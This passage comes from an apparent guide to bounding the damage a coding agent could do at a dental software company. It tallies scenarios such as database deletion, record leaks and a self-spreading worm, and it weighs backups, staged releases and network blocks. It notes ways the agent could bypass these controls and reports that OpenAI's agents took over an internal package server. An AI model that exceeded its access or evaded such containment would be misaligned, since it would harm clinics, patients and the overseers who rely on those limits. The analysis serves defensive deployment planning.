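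3. **How damage adds up.** A single command is enough for the deletion, so Z is one. A leak might take two code changes that each look harmless. Nobody has searched for such combinations, so Z for a leak is a guess.
4. **Action rate.** The agent's logs show about 200 actions an hour. Nothing prevents it from going faster or starting more copies of itself.
5. **Time to detection.** Clinics would call within minutes if their appointments disappeared. A hidden security hole could take months to find, and the company guesses 90 days.
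6. **Stopping and repair.** In a drill, an engineer cancelled the agent's credentials in ten minutes. This does nothing about code the agent has already released or records that someone has already copied.

The guess of 90 days is not unusually pessimistic. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest of the company's security incidents, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months by Anthropic's own account. It adds that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Without that disclosure, the delay could have been longer. A dental software company probably has fewer people looking for such problems than Anthropic.

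In 90 days, the coding agent would take 432,000 actions, so kρ would be far too high to be useful. The company can get a more useful estimate by working out a few scenarios separately. It guesses that each clinic loses $50 for every working hour without the software.

| Scenario | Calculation | Cost to everyone affected |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty release stops the service for 4 hours | 500 clinics × 4 hours × $50 | $100,000 |
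| The agent deletes the database and backups, and clinics lose 80 working hours | 500 × 80 × $50, plus 800,000 records × $5 | $6 million |
| A hidden security hole leaks every record | 800,000 records × $10 to $100 | $8 million to $80 million |
| The agent releases a self-spreading program | Halstead and Righetti's range for worms today | $10 billion to $150 billion |

The highest figure is 1.5 million times the lowest, and even the highest isn't an upper bound, because the table contains only the scenarios someone at the company thought of. For instance, an attacker who got into the clinics' own computers through the security hole could do harm that no row includes.

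If the company leaves out the last row because it doubts its agent could build such a program, it should recheck that assumption whenever it changes models.

### Changes that turn guesses into bounds

Reducing what the agent can reach would help more than refining these guesses. First, the company could keep a nightly copy of the database with a different provider, under credentials the agent can't obtain, and make it impossible for anyone to delete a copy for 30 days. If the agent then deleted everything it could reach, the clinics would lose only what they had entered since the previous night. If the software accepts at most 20,000 new entries a day, the company can replace its guess about losing every record with a bound of 20,000 entries, or $100,000 at $5 each, although the $5 is still a guess.

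The restore time is also an estimate, but the company can improve it by practising. If a test restore takes six hours, the clinics lose $150,000 of working time (500 × 6 × $50), so the deletion costs about $250,000 in all, down from $6 million. The lower figure holds only if someone notices the damage while a good copy still exists. If the agent changes a few patients' allergies each day and nobody notices for 31 days, every remaining copy will contain some of the errors.

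A staged release limits the damage from faulty code. The company could have its release system send each new version to five clinics and withdraw it automatically after 24 hours unless an engineer approves it for the others. An unapproved version can then disrupt at most five clinics for 24 hours, or 120 clinic-hours, which comes to $6,000 at $50 per clinic-hour. Before the change, the outage affected all 500 clinics and its four-hour length was a guess.

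This bound holds only if the agent can no longer run commands on the live servers, because it could otherwise bypass the release system. The five clinics also need a separate database. If the new version connects to the shared one, it can damage or expose all 800,000 records on its first day, even though only five clinics are using it. A staged release also helps little with a security hole that stays hidden for 90 days, because an engineer will probably approve the new version after one day. If the agent has written a fix for a known hole, a staged release can increase the harm, because the other 495 clinics would have to wait a day for the fix.

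The third change is to block the agent's machine from opening connections to the internet. If something outside the agent enforces the block, and attempts to get around it by every known route fail, the agent can't send patient records to a stranger or release a self-spreading program directly from that machine. The company has to test indirect routes too, such as the internal server that supplied software packages, which OpenAI's agents took over. The dental company's agent would presumably also need packages. The company could put a fixed set of them on the agent's machine, but the agent would then be less useful whenever it needed a new one.

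But the agent's code also runs on the live servers and the clinics' computers, all of which can connect to the internet. A worm (a self-spreading program) hidden in a new version could start from any of them. Releasing the new version to five clinics first wouldn't help much, because a worm can start from one computer. To turn the guess of $10 billion to $150 billion into a bound, the company would have to block outbound connections from everything that runs the agent's code, which it can do for its own servers but not for the clinics' computers. If the clinics used the software through a web browser, which restricts what a page can do to a computer, a worm would have far fewer ways to start from their computers, but the company would be relying on the browser having no serious flaws.

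| Change of scope | Guess it replaces | Bound after the change | What the bound doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backups | The agent may destroy all 800,000 records for good | At most 20,000 entries lost in one deletion | Errors that nobody notices for 30 days |
| Staged release | A fault may stop all 500 clinics for an unknown time | At most 120 clinic-hours for each unapproved version | Hidden faults that an engineer approves |
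| No outbound network | A program may spread from the agent's machine to any computer | No connection from that machine to the internet | Code that runs on live servers or at clinics |

The hidden security hole is the only scenario that none of these changes limits. An attacker could use it to copy the records without the agent opening any connection. A leak can't expose more records than the company holds, so the company can lower the maximum by deleting the records of former patients. If that removes 500,000 records, a leak can expose at most 300,000. But if the company's limit is 1,000 leaked records, the deployment still doesn't meet the low-stakes condition, because a single bad change could expose 300 times as many.
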